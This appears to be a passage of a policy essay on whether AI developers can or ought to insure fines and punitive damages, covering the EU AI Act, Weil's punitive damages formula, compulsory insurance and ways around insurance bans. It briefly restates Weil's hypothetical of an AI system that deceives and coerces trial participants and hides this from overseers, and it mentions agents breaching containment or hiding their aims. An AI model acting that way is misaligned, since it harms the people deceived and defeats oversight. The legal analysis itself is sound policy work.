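Suppose a retailer with a turnover of €500m trains its staff on the Act and keeps a register of its AI systems. One branch manager then switches on software that infers employees' emotions from camera footage, which the Act prohibits in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. The retailer could be fined up to €35m.

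| What the policyholder must show | Fines the insurer could still pay | Would it cover the retailer? |
|---|---|---|
| That it obeyed the whole Act | None, unless the regulator fined it by mistake | No |
| That it complied when it bought the policy | Fines for later breaches | Yes |
| That it had proper governance, such as training and records | Fines for breaches that happened despite it, but not for lacking it | Probably |
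| Nothing | Fines for any breach the policy doesn't otherwise exclude | Yes, unless a court treats the manager's act as the company's own |

The strictest version of the condition, compliance with the whole Act, would make the cover for fines almost worthless. It would also make cover for defence costs awkward, because the company would have to prove its innocence to the insurer before the insurer helped it do the same with the regulator. QBE advertises cover for violations, so its condition is more likely to concern governance than the whole Act. AXA XL, another large insurer, offers to cover liability for breaking the AI Act, according to Insurtech Insights' *AXA XL Introduces New Cyber Coverage for Gen AI Risks*.

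The AI cover may also have limits like those in QBE's ordinary British cyber policy. The *Cyber and Data Security Insurance Policy Terms* cover fines for breaches of data protection law "to the extent insurable by law" and exclude most other fines, so without separate AI cover, the policyholder would probably have to pay a fine under the AI Act. The policy also excludes the company's own deliberate or reckless acts but not an employee's misconduct, much like the rule for vicarious liability. If the AI cover has similar terms, the retailer could recover some of its fine in a country that allows this, but a company whose board approved the cameras could not.

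The amounts are small in any case. QBE pays at most 2.5% of the policy's limit for AI Act fines, according to Tom's Hardware. QBE's *QCyberProtect coverage sheet* gives a standard maximum limit of $10m, although larger customers can negotiate more. At that limit, QBE would pay at most $250,000, which is less than 1% of the retailer's maximum fine and one six-thousandth of the bill for a frontier developer that owed $1.5bn.

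In April, the Financial Times treated such caps as a sign that insurers were pulling back. Assured (2026), a British cyber insurance firm, replied that most policies had never expressly covered these losses, so a low cap can still be an improvement. QBE told Assured that it was expanding its AI cover. Under such a cap, the policyholder still bears nearly all of a large fine.

### How closely premiums could follow care

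Insurers usually learn from claims which customers are careful, but with frontier developers this would take a very long time. Suppose, as before, that a careful developer has a 1% chance of a $1bn penalty each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart, and thinks both equally likely, would charge about $30m a year. After ten years without a penalty, it should still think there is a 40% chance that the developer is careless, because even careless developers usually avoid a penalty for that long. Its price would fall only to about $26m. The developer in the earlier example would have spent $20m a year on a safeguard, and after a decade would get a discount of $4m a year.

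Claims from other AI companies give insurers limited help. CSIS lists AI-related losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada owed after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information, to the $1.5bn Anthropic settlement. Many losses also never appear in the figures. Allianz Commercial has warned that AI losses are going unnoticed in cyber, directors' and liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market, surveyed 144 participants in 2025 and found that most answers about AI were based on opinion rather than data.

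An insurer can ask about precautions without waiting for claims. Gallagher (2025), an insurance broker, told clients to expect questionnaires about how they attack their own models to find faults, who approves new systems, and whether they can undo a bad release. It expected companies with good records to get better treatment at renewal. This gives companies a useful reason to keep records and have a plan, but much less reason to find out whether the plan works, because the insurer relies mostly on what they write about themselves.

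Independent inspections would give insurers better evidence. CSIS proposes that governments license organisations to verify companies' AI controls and that a federal agency collect incident reports, as one does for aviation. The yearly audits in Illinois's bill could also help if developers showed them to insurers. An auditor can confirm that a developer isolated its test servers, but nobody yet knows how much any given safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which an insurer needs to know to set a discount.

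Insurance policies also usually last a year, and a developer might release several models in that time. The safeguards that contained one model may not contain the next. QBE's British cyber policy requires customers to report any material change to their business or risks within 30 days, and QBE need not cover liabilities arising from the change until it has confirmed that it will. If a major release counted as a material change, the insurer could inspect each new model and adjust the premium. But developers might not want to wait for an insurer's approval, and the insurer would need staff who could judge the model quickly.

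Inspection also has to be worth its cost to the insurer. The table uses the same safeguard, which cuts the yearly chance of a claim from 5% to 1%, and assumes that any claim uses up the whole limit.

| Most the insurer would pay | Yearly saving to the insurer from the safeguard |
|---|---|
| $250,000, QBE's cap on a $10m policy | $10,000 |
| $1m, one violation of SB 53 | $40,000 |
| $50m, the top specialist limit | $2m |
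| $300m, OpenAI's reported cover | $12m |
| $1bn, full cover for a large penalty | $40m |

No insurer would spend more on supervising a developer than the supervision could save it. It might read a questionnaire for $10,000 a year and could hire a serious team of inspectors for $12m. But OpenAI's insurance covers a range of AI risks, and it is unclear whether any of it would pay penalties.

This matters less for a large developer, because a limit well below the possible penalty leaves it with most of its incentive to take care. Even with $300m of cover, a developer facing a $1bn penalty would save $28m a year by buying the $20m safeguard, provided it could pay the rest of the penalty. Low limits therefore do more than risk-based pricing to keep large developers careful, and insurers would weaken that incentive if they raised limits before learning to inspect AI developers.

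## When a penalty is larger than the company can pay

The safeguard example has mostly assumed that the developer could pay a $1bn penalty, but many AI companies could not. A company can't lose more than it has, so once a penalty exceeds its assets, a bigger one doesn't deter it any further. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance could make it more careful, but only if the law lets an insurer pay the penalty.

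### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so they take no more care than if the harm were $30,000.

Suppose a developer with $200m in assets faces the 5% yearly chance of a $1bn penalty. It can lose at most $200m, so its expected loss is $10m a year. The $20m safeguard would cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $2m. The developer would be spending $20m to save $8m, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. It makes this choice even though the safeguard would cut expected penalties by $40m. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $500m in assets.

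The company won't insure voluntarily either. Full cover would cost it $50m a year, while its expected loss without insurance is $10m a year. Four-fifths of the premium would cover the $800m of the penalty that the company couldn't pay itself. Shavell shows that a company that cares only about average costs will never buy cover in this position. A company that dislikes risk may buy it, but only if its assets are large enough.

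The problem is smaller when the law penalises only companies that took too little care. If a developer with the safeguard owed nothing even after an accident, buying it would remove its whole 5% chance of a penalty, not just four points of it. The safeguard would then pay for itself for a company with $400m in assets, but the $200m company still wouldn't buy it.

Judgment-proof companies may also take on projects they should avoid. Suppose releasing a model would earn $25m a year, and the penalty matches the harm an accident would cause. Even with the safeguard, the release costs society $30m a year, so it isn't worthwhile. But the company expects to lose only $10m a year without the safeguard, so it releases the model and expects to make $15m a year.

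Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect, and a study by Boomhower that found compulsory insurance can help. Trout also describes an opposite effect. Money a company spends on safety is money it would otherwise lose in bankruptcy, so safety spending effectively costs it slightly less. This hardly matters for rare accidents, and in the example it is worth about $200,000 a year.

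### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to buy full cover for the penalty. The table compares the $200m company with one that has $5bn.

| | Yearly saving from the safeguard, $200m company | Yearly saving, $5bn company |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, or a ban on it | $8m, so it doesn't buy | $40m, so it buys |
| Compulsory cover, premium varies with care | $40m, so it buys | $40m, so it buys |
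| Compulsory cover, flat premium | Nothing, so it doesn't buy | Nothing, so it doesn't buy |

Compulsory cover gives a poor company the same reason to be careful as a rich one, provided the premium depends on how careful the company is. A ban on insuring penalties would rule this out, leaving the poor company as careless as before while the rich one stayed careful. Where insurance is voluntary, though, a ban does little harm, because the poor company wouldn't have bought cover.

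Compulsory cover at a flat premium makes the small company less careful. In Shavell's example, which has the same figures, an electricity company worth $200m must carry a $1bn policy for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its staff, the company may cut the training, because its own $200m is no longer at risk. Similarly, the developer would pay up to $8m a year for a safeguard this effective if it were uninsured, and nothing if it were insured.

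Real premiums only partly reflect how careful a company is. Full cover makes a company more careful than no cover if the share of the insurer's saving passed on to the customer is larger than the company's assets divided by the penalty. If that share were 40%, a rough figure taken from malpractice insurance, the safeguard would save any fully insured developer $16m a year. That is twice what the $200m company would save uninsured, so insurance would make it more careful, but not enough to spend $20m on the safeguard. A company with $600m in assets would save $24m uninsured, so insurance would stop it from buying the safeguard.

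The case against a ban is weaker when an accident also leads to compensation. Suppose, as before, that the $1bn consists of $600m in compensation and a $400m penalty. If the law requires cover for the compensation and bans it for the penalty, the safeguard saves the insurer $24m a year. If the insurer passes all of that on in a lower premium, the $200m company saves $32m a year, including $8m from the lower risk of losing its own assets to the penalty. That is enough for it to buy the safeguard despite the ban. A ban therefore does the most harm when the penalty makes up most of what the company owes, as a large punitive award might.

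Compulsory cover could also drive out small developers whose products are worth the risk. A $50m premium would take a quarter of the $200m company's assets every year. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory cover with requiring companies to have a certain amount of money before they can start. An asset requirement also excludes some worthwhile companies, since many could afford the average cost of their accidents but not the whole cost of one. But it doesn't weaken the remaining companies' incentives to take care, so it may be the better rule when insurers can't observe how careful companies are. AI insurers can't observe this well yet, which favours an asset requirement for now.

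A legislature could also make a parent company or investors liable for a developer's penalties. New Zealand's ban on insuring safety fines has the opposite effect, because it forbids a parent company from agreeing to reimburse its subsidiary for those fines. A country that copied that ban for AI would need to make parents directly liable. Otherwise, a rich company could put its riskiest models in a subsidiary with little money.

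### Which AI developers could pay

Trout asked which developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20bn, roughly the most that any company can insure by combining policies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. Their annual revenues in 2025 were between $30m and $100m, and most of their value lay in staff and know-how, which a bankruptcy court can't easily sell.

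It was less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay. Trout thought that either might raise the money from investors, unless the disaster deterred them. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7bn in 2024, but it reportedly lost $5bn that year, so it already depended on investors, who valued it at $300bn in March 2025. It is unclear how much of its $1.5bn copyright settlement Anthropic is paying from its own funds, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

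The penalties in current AI laws would rarely bankrupt companies of this size, but the damages from a catastrophe could. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion and notes that AI might help someone release a worse virus. No developer could pay compensation on that scale, so every developer is judgment-proof for the worst disasters.

Trout once treated companies' inability to pay as the industry's main problem, but now thinks the race between developers matters more. Trout expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents. The simple model also leaves out future profits. A start-up with $200m in the bank might be worth $2bn to its investors, who would lose all of it in a bankruptcy. They would probably put in another $1bn to save the company, so they have the same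 reason as a rich company to buy the safeguard. The start-ups to worry about are those with little money and poor prospects.

### Charging for disasters that didn't happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes too large for any company to compensate. He would have juries add punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that the award reflects the disaster the developer risked as well as the harm it did.

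In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10m. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn on average, which is an expected loss of $2bn. Nobody could have collected $1tn in damages after the catastrophe, so Weil would add the $2bn to this award as punitive damages, or $20m for each victim.

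The general formula is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one victim's punitive award. N is the expected cost of disasters too large to compensate, based on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the expected compensation for everyone the system harms. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury would also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

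In the drug trial, N is $2bn and each victim receives a hundredth of the compensation. The last fraction is 1 because all the injuries had the same cause, so each victim's award is $20m. Suppose instead that the system deceived only 50 of the victims, and an ordinary dosing bug injured the other 50. If EP is 1 for the deceived victims and 0.2 for the others, EA is 0.6. Each deceived victim would then receive about $33m and each of the others about $7m. The total is still $2bn, but most of it goes to the deceived victims, whose injuries were more closely related to the danger.

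The punitive damages depend on the risk the developer took, not on how many people it hurt. If the developer had prevented 90 of the 100 injuries without reducing the risk of catastrophe, it would owe $1m in compensation but still owe $2bn in punitive damages. To reduce them, it would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe or prevent every injury.

Because CT is an expected figure, awards should be larger when the accident was unlikely. Weil's figure of $20m is in effect the award for an accident that was certain to happen. If the accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the expected compensation was $1m, and under the formula each victim gets $200m, or $20bn in all, which is about as much as any company can insure. If such accidents are rarer still, the punitive award itself becomes too large to collect.

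Weil accepts this limit. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he writes that if there are 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for disasters up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss. If there are only ten, the maximum is ten times that loss. With a maximum insurable loss of $10bn, those figures are $10tn and $100bn.

### Would these awards have to be insurable?

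Weil calls catastrophes "uninsurable" in the sense that commercial insurers won't cover them. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says that policies tend to top out at around $10bn. Courts could start with a low threshold for what counts as uninsurable, then raise it to $100bn for a developer that managed to buy a policy that large.

A company can generally insure legally against having to pay compensation for a trillion-dollar disaster, unless it acted wilfully, but nobody sells that much cover. A group of insurers could cover a $2bn punitive award, but California, New York and Illinois all broadly forbid insurance for punitive damages.

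Weil's scheme needs insurance for a company with $200m, but not for one that could pay $2bn itself. The smaller company would treat a $2bn award as a $200m one, and so bear only a tenth of the risk it created. Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to set aside enough money, couldn't release the system.

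Weil says little about whether this insurance would pay the punitive awards. The Lawfare essay with the drug trial example says developers should bear catastrophic risk "either directly or via private insurance". *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a report for insurers, comes closest to an answer by suggesting that insurers might underwrite liabilities from "near miss" scenarios. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues at length for compulsory insurance but doesn't settle the question. If the policies excluded punitive awards, the scheme would do little about catastrophic risk from small developers.

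There is a good argument for letting insurers pay these awards. Even Judge Wisdom, in *McNulty*, left insurers free to pay "punitive" damages for simple negligence, and Weil would award them against careful developers too. Weil's awards would work more like a price for risk than a punishment, and an insurer that charged for the risk in advance would be doing what he wants. But a court applying New York's ban might bar coverage just because the awards are called "punitive damages", so a legislature that adopted the scheme should say that insurers can pay them.

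### Objections to Weil's scheme

Existing law is a serious obstacle. Courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that few victims of AI accidents could prove either. The $20m award is also 200 times the victim's compensation, far above the single-digit multiples that *State Farm* generally allows. At nine times their compensation, the 100 victims would together receive $90m in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $2bn.

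Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop the recklessness requirement but doubts that they will. The economists Polinsky and Shavell long ago urged courts to base punitive damages on how often wrongdoers escape liability, and courts haven't done so. Weil therefore looks to legislatures. A statute would warn developers in advance, which might ease the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice, but not necessarily its concern about the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

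Juries would also have to estimate tiny probabilities of disasters that have never happened. If one expert puts the chance of a $1tn catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the award could be $2bn or $20m, depending on which one the jury believes. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate when they decide how strict to be, and must do so before any system has failed. Individual awards needn't be accurate as long as juries don't consistently set them too high or too low. That may be enough to deter a developer, which responds to the average award it expects. It helps an insurer less, because the insurer might have to pay one enormous award and would charge extra for the uncertainty.

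The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a stricter formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. It raises damages according to how many dangerous features on a checklist the accident involved. Weil finds this formula arbitrary because many of the features, such as self-improvement, are matters of degree. Weil would accept a simpler formula than S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA) if someone found a good one, because developers could more easily predict what they would owe.

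Developers might respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and says it is why the formula should give so much weight to EP, the link between each injury and the risk of disaster. Weil (2026) adds that the same precautions often work against both, since a much worse disaster might also begin with the weakened safeguards and breached containment behind the Hugging Face intrusion. This is plausible for an agent that breaks out clumsily, but less reassuring for one that hides its aims until it can do great damage, because such an agent might cause no small accidents at all. Weil says that if small accidents turn out to be rare, governments may need something like the approval process for new drugs.

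A post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers are unlikely to model AI risks accurately or to make their customers take meaningful precautions. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. They can set a price at which they are willing to provide coverage without knowing the exact probability of a loss, and they can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess, which would give developers a reason to be open about them.

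But the argument for insurers, like the argument for liability, fails when the damages are too large to pay. A trillion-dollar claim would bankrupt an insurer too, so the insurer has no more reason to worry about one than a hired auditor does. Weil recognises this, and would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant operators have to buy insurance, and if one reactor has an accident, the operators of all the others may also have to contribute. Operators owe nothing above a fixed limit, so the public in effect bears any harm beyond it.

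Trout has argued for a similar approach to AI. For a narrow set of catastrophes, the developer alone would be liable up to a limit, whether or not it was careful. Weil rejects the limit because it protects developers from the losses they most need to worry about. Regulators also know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of a very capable AI system.

If the law limits liability to $1bn and requires insurance up to that amount, a company with $50bn can lose at most $1bn. A company with $200m has more at stake than it would without the requirement, as long as its premium depends on how careful it is. A ban on insurance keeps the rich company's money at risk but does not increase what the poor one has at stake. To address both cases, a legislature could require insurance up to $1bn and leave liability above that unlimited.

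Weil does like the shared contributions. Oxford Law Blogs describes a version for AI, called shared residual liability, in which frontier developers would jointly pay whatever the responsible developer couldn't. If a developer with $200m caused a $1bn loss, its rivals would owe the other $800m, which gives them good reason to watch it closely. The responsible developer would still lose everything it had, unlike a member of the mutual insurer that Trout proposes.

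The government could also charge developers directly for catastrophic risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers, and charge each one a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a survey designed to reward honest answers. In Weil's example, the fee would be about $2bn. The developer would pay it whether or not a smaller accident ever happened, which avoids Weil's problem with rare warnings. Because the fee isn't a penalty, nobody would have to decide whether it was insurable.

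### What the victims receive

Civil penalties go to the state, so insuring them doesn't compensate anyone directly. But it can change how much victims receive when the company can't pay everyone. Suppose a developer has $200m of its own and a $300m insurance policy, and owes victims $400m in compensation and the state a $200m penalty. It is $100m short.

| | Victims receive | State receives |
|---|---|---|
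| Policy pays the penalty first | $300m | $200m |
| Law forbids the policy to pay the penalty | $367m | $133m |
| Victims come first for all the money | $400m | $100m |

The middle row assumes that the company's own $200m goes to the victims and the state in proportion to what each is still owed. Here a ban gives the victims $67m more than they would get if the insurer paid the penalty first, because one policy limit covers both debts. Every dollar the insurer pays the state leaves a dollar less of insurance for the victims.

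The effect reverses if the policy doesn't cover the victims' losses. Insurers often exclude particular kinds of AI harm. Suppose the same developer owes $100m in compensation that its policy excludes, on top of the $200m penalty. If the insurer can pay the penalty, the company can compensate the victims in full from its own money. Under a ban, the victims and the state share the company's $200m, and the victims receive about $67m.

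Separate limits would avoid most of this. QBE's cap on AI Act fines, 2.5% of the policy's limit, leaves nearly all of the limit for other claims. A legislature that made insurance compulsory could go further and require policies to pay compensation before any penalty.

Punitive damages usually go to victims, so victims as a group gain when an insurer can pay them. But large awards to some victims can leave less for others. If the developer in Weil's drug trial had only $200m and no insurance, the first ten people to collect their $20m awards would take practically all of it. The other 90 wouldn't recover even the $100,000 each had lost.

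Requiring companies to carry insurance is the obvious way to protect victims, but Shavell points out that it may make accidents more likely if insurers can't tell how careful the companies are. In that case, it might be better for potential victims to buy their own insurance, or for the state to run a compensation fund. A hospital, for example, can buy insurance against hackers, though it might not cover an attack by a rogue AI agent.

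## Can a ban on insuring penalties be enforced?

A company that can't insure a penalty at home may still find someone else to pay it. Bermuda insurers sell policies that pay punitive damages in American states that forbid insuring them, and companies have made ordinary insurers pay part of their settlements with regulators. Some of these methods don't work for regulatory fines. A carefully drafted ban could stop most of them, but private promises between business partners to cover a penalty would be harder to stop.

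### Policies from Bermuda

The best-known way around a ban is a punitive damages wrap, a separate policy bought outside the US that pays punitive damages when state law forbids a company's American insurer to pay them. Several American insurers sell wraps through sister companies in Bermuda, according to Artex's *Bermuda Punitive*, a broker's guide. State regulators have little power over an insurer that does no business in their state. American judges may never see the policy either, because Bermuda insurance contracts very often send disputes to arbitration, according to the law firm Carey Olsen (2025).

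Porter, the general counsel of Chubb Bermuda, which sells wraps, tried to measure the demand in *A Review of the U.S. Punitive Damages Liability Landscape*. Juries in 45 large counties awarded $1.04bn in punitive damages in 2001. Only 3% of that was in states that placed no restriction on insuring punitive damages, 48% was in states with some restriction, and 49% was in states where the law was unsettled or didn't allow such awards. But Dallas and Miami-Dade counties accounted for nearly two-thirds of the money, so another year might look quite different.

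Wraps pay only after a final trial judgment, so a company that settles gets nothing from its wrap, and they usually don't cover lawyers' fees. Whatever the American insurer pays in compensation also reduces the amount left in the wrap. Suppose a developer with a $10m deductible owes $20m in compensation and $80m in punitive damages, and has a $50m wrap, the most that Chubb advertises. The American insurer pays $10m of the compensation, which leaves $40m in the wrap for the punitive damages. The developer pays the remaining $50m, compared with $90m without the wrap.

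A standard wrap policy covers punitive damages awarded by a jury, so it wouldn't pay a regulator's fine. A Bermuda insurer could write a policy that did. In 2018 the trade publication StrategicRisk reported that brokers were asking about using Bermuda to insure fines under the EU's data protection law. One underwriter admitted not knowing whether such a policy would work.

### Choosing a friendlier law

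Some American policies let the policyholder choose the state law that most favours cover for punitive damages. The clause usually limits the choice to places with some connection to the case. IRMI's *Most Favored Venue Wording* lists the places where the damages were awarded, where the wrongdoing occurred, and where the company or its insurer is incorporated or has its headquarters. A developer incorporated in Delaware that owed punitive damages in California could ask for Delaware law.

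Porter doubts that courts would enforce these clauses. American courts normally respect a choice of law, but they can refuse if it would defeat their own state's public policy, which is exactly what these clauses are meant to do. Porter's company sells the competing product, but TransRe's *Punitive Damages, Extra Contractual Obligations, and Losses In Excess Of Policy Limits* (2023) also warns that an explicit promise to cover punitive damages can't override state law. The result may depend on where the dispute is heard, since a Delaware judge has less reason than a California judge to protect California's policy.

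A clause choosing the law most favourable to insuring penalties helps with regulatory fines only if the policy covers fines. Clear Channel, an advertising company, had a policy with such a clause, but the policy excluded civil penalties. When Clear Channel owed a civil penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the company and its insurer agreed that the policy didn't cover it (Winston, 2026, *Clear Channel Outdoor Holdings, Inc. v. Illinois National Insurance Company*).

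### Captives and promises from partners

A developer could also set up a captive, an insurer it owns. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *2023 Cyber Underwriting Report* (2024) reports that Bermuda has more cyber captives than anywhere else. A captive can agree to pay fines that no outside insurer would cover, but it moves the penalty out of the developer's group only if it buys reinsurance. If a captive paid a $100m fine and a reinsurer repaid it $90m, the group would bear $10m.

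Insuring through a captive may also have a tax advantage. American companies pay 21% federal tax on their profits and generally can't deduct fines. If a developer could deduct $100m in premiums to its captive and then use the money to pay a fine, taxpayers would in effect pay $21m of it.

A promise by a business partner, such as a cloud provider, to cover a penalty works as well for fines as for punitive damages, unless a statute or court forbids it. Even if a court wouldn't enforce the promise, the cloud provider could keep it informally by cutting its prices after the fine.

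### What a settlement calls the money

Companies usually settle with regulators, and the two sides can negotiate what to call each part of the payment. In 2006 the investment bank Bear Stearns agreed to pay the SEC $250m over improper trading by its clients, with $90m as a penalty and $160m as "disgorgement", which means giving up illegal profits. Of the $160m, $140m represented its clients' profits. J.P. Morgan, which took over Bear Stearns in 2008, claimed the $140m from insurers whose policy excluded "fines or penalties imposed by law".

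New York's highest court ruled in 2013 that public policy didn't bar the claim, because the profits belonged to other people. In 2021 it held that the $140m wasn't a penalty, according to The D&O Diary's *New York's Highest Court Holds SEC Disgorgement Payment Not a Penalty* (2021). Lowenstein Sandler's *New York's Highest Court Says D&O Insurers Must Cover Disgorgement Payments* (2021) explains that the judges read "penalty" as a reasonable policyholder would, to mean "non-compensatory, purely punitive monetary sanctions". Bear Stearns had calculated the $140m from its clients' gains, as a measure of the harm to investors. Freeman's *The $140 Million Paid by Bear Stearns to the SEC to Settle* (2021) points out that the $90m had no such basis. Judge Rivera dissented, arguing that the ruling undermined the SEC's efforts to discourage future violations.

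The label therefore wasn't enough in New York, and J.P. Morgan needed evidence of how the parties had reached the number. The Delaware court in *Clear Channel* was more generous. The SEC found that the company's Chinese subsidiary had bribed officials, and at first it wanted $32.4m in disgorgement and an $18.8m penalty. When talks stalled, it suggested agreeing on a range for the total and then working out how to reach it. They settled on $16.4m in disgorgement, $3.8m in interest and a $6m penalty. The insurer, part of AIG, argued that the disgorgement was really another penalty. Judge Winston disagreed, finding no sign that the two sides had colluded or discussed insurance. The disgorged profits were Clear Channel's own, and all the money went to the US Treasury, yet the disgorgement and interest, 77% of the settlement, were insurable.

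Suppose a state and an AI developer agree on a $100m settlement. If all of it is a penalty and the law bans insurance for penalties, the developer pays $100m. If they instead label $80m of it as surrendered profits, and the developer's policy covers surrendered profits above a $10m deductible, the developer pays $30m. The state receives $100m either way, so it has no reason to object unless it cares about deterrence. The insurer has a much stronger reason to object, but it may learn of the split too late. Clear Channel didn't tell AIG the size of the settlement offers until August 2023, a month before the SEC issued its order.

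Disgorgement may also become more common. IMA's *Executive Risk Solutions* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has allowed the SEC to seek it without proving that investors lost money. A fine under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act would be harder to relabel, because that article provides only for fines. California's section 533.5 also leaves less room for relabeling, because it bars cover for restitution as well as penalties.

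| Method | Punitive damages | Regulatory fines |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda wrap | Yes, after a final trial judgment | Not under the usual terms |
| Choice-of-law clause | Doubtful | Only if the policy covers fines and a connected place allows it |
| Captive | Only if it buys reinsurance | Only if it buys reinsurance |
| Partner's promise | Yes, unless the law forbids it | Yes, unless the law forbids it |
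| Relabelled settlement | Yes, often as compensation | Yes, if the regulator can also seek another kind of payment |

### What regulators have tried

The SEC uses settlement terms to restrict the insurance of penalties. In 2003 ten Wall Street firms agreed to pay $875m over conflicts of interest among their research analysts. According to an SEC fact sheet, the firms could not deduct the penalties from their taxes or claim them from insurers. Two analysts, Jack Grubman and Henry Blodget, accepted a wider restriction that barred them from recovering their penalties from an insurer "or other third party". Some SEC settlements now rule out reimbursement from any source. These terms apply only to the penalty, so a company in Clear Channel's position can still insure its disgorgement.

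If the case goes to trial, the defendant makes no such promise and the SEC depends on the judge. One federal judge ordered a former Goldman Sachs employee to pay $650,000 and barred him from recovering it from Goldman, but not from anyone else.

Promises in settlements are also hard to police. Until May 2026, the SEC made settling defendants promise not to deny its allegations in public. Its only remedy for a breach was to ask a court to reopen the case, and it knew of no instance of having done so, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A promise not to accept insurance payments is probably even harder to enforce, because those payments are private. The SEC has dropped the rule on denials but kept its other settlement terms, according to Mondaq's *SEC Rescinds No-Deny Settlement Policy*.

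The American rule against insuring bank directors' civil penalties restricts the buyer, and it had little effect while nobody checked. The FDIC's 2013 reminder to banks, *Director and Officer Liability Insurance Policies, Exclusions, and Indemnification*, says the rule applies even if the director repays the bank for the cover. But it concerns only what banks buy, so it leaves open whether a director could buy a policy personally.

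New Zealand's threat to fine insurers works against one with an office in the country, but prosecuting one in Bermuda would be much harder.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's insurance code | Insurers | Partners' promises, and perhaps a foreign policy that a parent company holds |
| New Zealand's safety law | Insurers, buyers and anyone who promises to reimburse | Fines under other laws |
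| California's section 533.5 | Insurers | Partners' promises |
| SEC's 2003 terms for firms | The firms that settled | Disgorgement and partners' promises |
| US bank rule | Banks | Perhaps a policy that a director buys personally |

### Developers that operate worldwide

A multinational can easily avoid a ban in one country. Suppose an Italian authority fines a developer's Italian subsidiary €10m. Italy's ban would void a policy the subsidiary had bought, but the American parent might have a Bermuda policy that covers fines on any company in the group. The insurer could pay the parent, and the parent could pass the money to its subsidiary, without involving an Italian insurer or court.

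The largest developers have little reason to evade a ban. They can easily pay the small American penalties from their own funds, which is what a ban is meant to achieve. A $50m Bermuda policy that covered fines would pay only about 3% of a $1.5bn fine under the AI Act. Evasion matters most for a mid-sized developer facing a penalty of perhaps $60m, because one such policy could pay most of it.

### Drafting a ban that holds

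An AI statute would have to apply to the developer, because the state can punish a developer that does business there even if it has no power over the insurer. The statute should forbid developers from buying cover for penalties anywhere in the world, including reinsurance through a captive insurer. The ban would mainly harm small developers, which would lose cover that might have kept them in business after a fine.

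The state would also need to know what coverage exists. New York could require the disclosure statements under its RAISE Act to list every policy and promise that might pay a penalty. This would cost little, although the state would have to keep the list confidential so that people suing a developer couldn't base their demands on its policy limits.

The sanction for breaking the ban has to account for the chance that violations will go undetected. If a forbidden policy pays out $50m and the state discovers one such payment in four, a $50m fine costs the developer $12.5m on average, so the policy is still worth having. The fine would have to be at least $200m to offset the payout on average.

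The statute would also need its own test of what counts as a penalty, or developers would relabel the payment. A simple rule would bar cover for punitive damages and for any payment the state keeps, apart from reimbursement of its own losses. That rule would have made Clear Channel's disgorgement uninsurable but still allowed cover for payments to victims. A wider ban could hurt victims. SIFMA's *JP Morgan v. Vigilant Insurance* (2021), a brief from the securities industry's trade association, argued that reading "penalties" broadly would reduce their compensation. The industry wanted the insurance money, but its argument is sound when a company can't pay everyone it owes.

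Defence costs should remain insurable. If they weren't, the state would face less opposition in court, but small companies might settle because they couldn't afford lawyers. An insurer that pays for the defence can also follow the negotiations and object if the parties disguise a penalty. The statute could help by requiring the developer to show its insurer any proposed split of the settlement before signing.

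A ban on business partners' promises to pay a company's fines would prohibit some useful contracts. When one company buys another, the seller often agrees to pay any fines for the acquired company's past conduct. The statute should allow this if the seller ran the company when it broke the law, because the penalty then falls on those responsible. It could void other partners' promises, as New Zealand's law does, but it would be very hard to prove that a partner had quietly given the company a discount to make up for a fine.

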